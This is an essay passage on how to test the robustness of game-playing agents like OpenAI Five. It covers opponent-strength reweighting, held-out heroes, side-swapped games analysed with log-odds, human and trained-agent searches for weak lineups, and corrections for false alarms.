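Win rates also need reweighting for the strength of the opponents. If an agent won 99.8% of its games against ordinary teams and 92% against top teams, and 5% of its games were against top teams, its overall win rate would be 99.4%, the same as in Arena. In a tournament with only top teams, it would lose about 14 times as often. One of nadipity's colleagues said the team had no private data on how its results varied with the opponents' ratings.

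To learn how an agent handles heroes outside its pool, developers have to leave some heroes out of training and test the agent on them. Repeating OpenAI's two-month training run 17 times, one after another, with a different hero missing each time, would take almost three years. Leaving out several heroes in one run would take much less time, though results for three or four heroes might not apply to the rest. Tests should also change one side's heroes at a time, as Wei and colleagues did.

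Some tests of this kind take almost no extra work. Whenever developers add a hero to the pool or a patch changes existing heroes, they can measure how well the agent plays those heroes before any further training. A member of OpenAI's team, dfarhi, explained in the same session that the agent's knowledge of the game would become a little more outdated with every patch, which is partly why OpenAI didn't keep it open to the public. Measuring how much worse it played after each patch would have been a good test of robustness.

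Swapping sides separates the strength of the lineup from the strength of the players. The agent and the human team play the same lineup twice, exchanging heroes for the second game, and then repeat this many times. If we again assume that advantages multiply the odds,

log-odds of winning with the stronger heroes = s + d
log-odds of winning with the weaker heroes = s − d

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, s is the agent's advantage in play and d is the advantage from the heroes. Averaging the two cancels d. For example, if the agent wins 95% of games with the stronger heroes and 80% with the weaker ones, the log-odds are 2.94 and 1.39. Their average is 2.17, which corresponds to a win rate of about 90% with an even lineup. The heroes alone would be worth a win rate of about 69% between equal players.

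A fully balanced test must also cancel out the advantage of playing on the Radiant side, so it needs four games per lineup instead of two.

The hardest part is finding the worst lineup. The agent's win estimates are a convenient starting point, because a program can rate every lineup in a small pool. But these estimates come from self-play and can be wrong for games against people. Sahni (2018) noticed that OpenAI Five's estimates had looked good at the Benchmark but were too optimistic against professionals, and argued that self-play hadn't exposed the agent to enough of the strategies people use.

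People should therefore take part in the search, ideally for a reward. If they pick five terrible heroes for the agent, the agent's loss will be uninformative. One solution is to let challengers choose all ten heroes but make them play the lineup from both sides. If they win more than half of their games with each team of five, unequal heroes can't explain the wins, and the agent must be playing that lineup worse than they are.

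Another option is to train a second agent to search for weaknesses, as Angliss and colleagues did in their Pokémon experiments. Their exploiters beat agents that had looked strong in ordinary tests.

Any search through many lineups will also produce false alarms. If testers play ten games on each of 1,000 lineups and the agent's true win rate is 90% on all of them, it will win six or fewer games on about 13 lineups. Testers should play a second round of games on the worst lineups, and developers should report only the second result as the win rate. Developers should also report how many people, games and hours went into the search, because failing to find a bad lineup in a weekend is much weaker evidence of robustness than failing to find one in six months.
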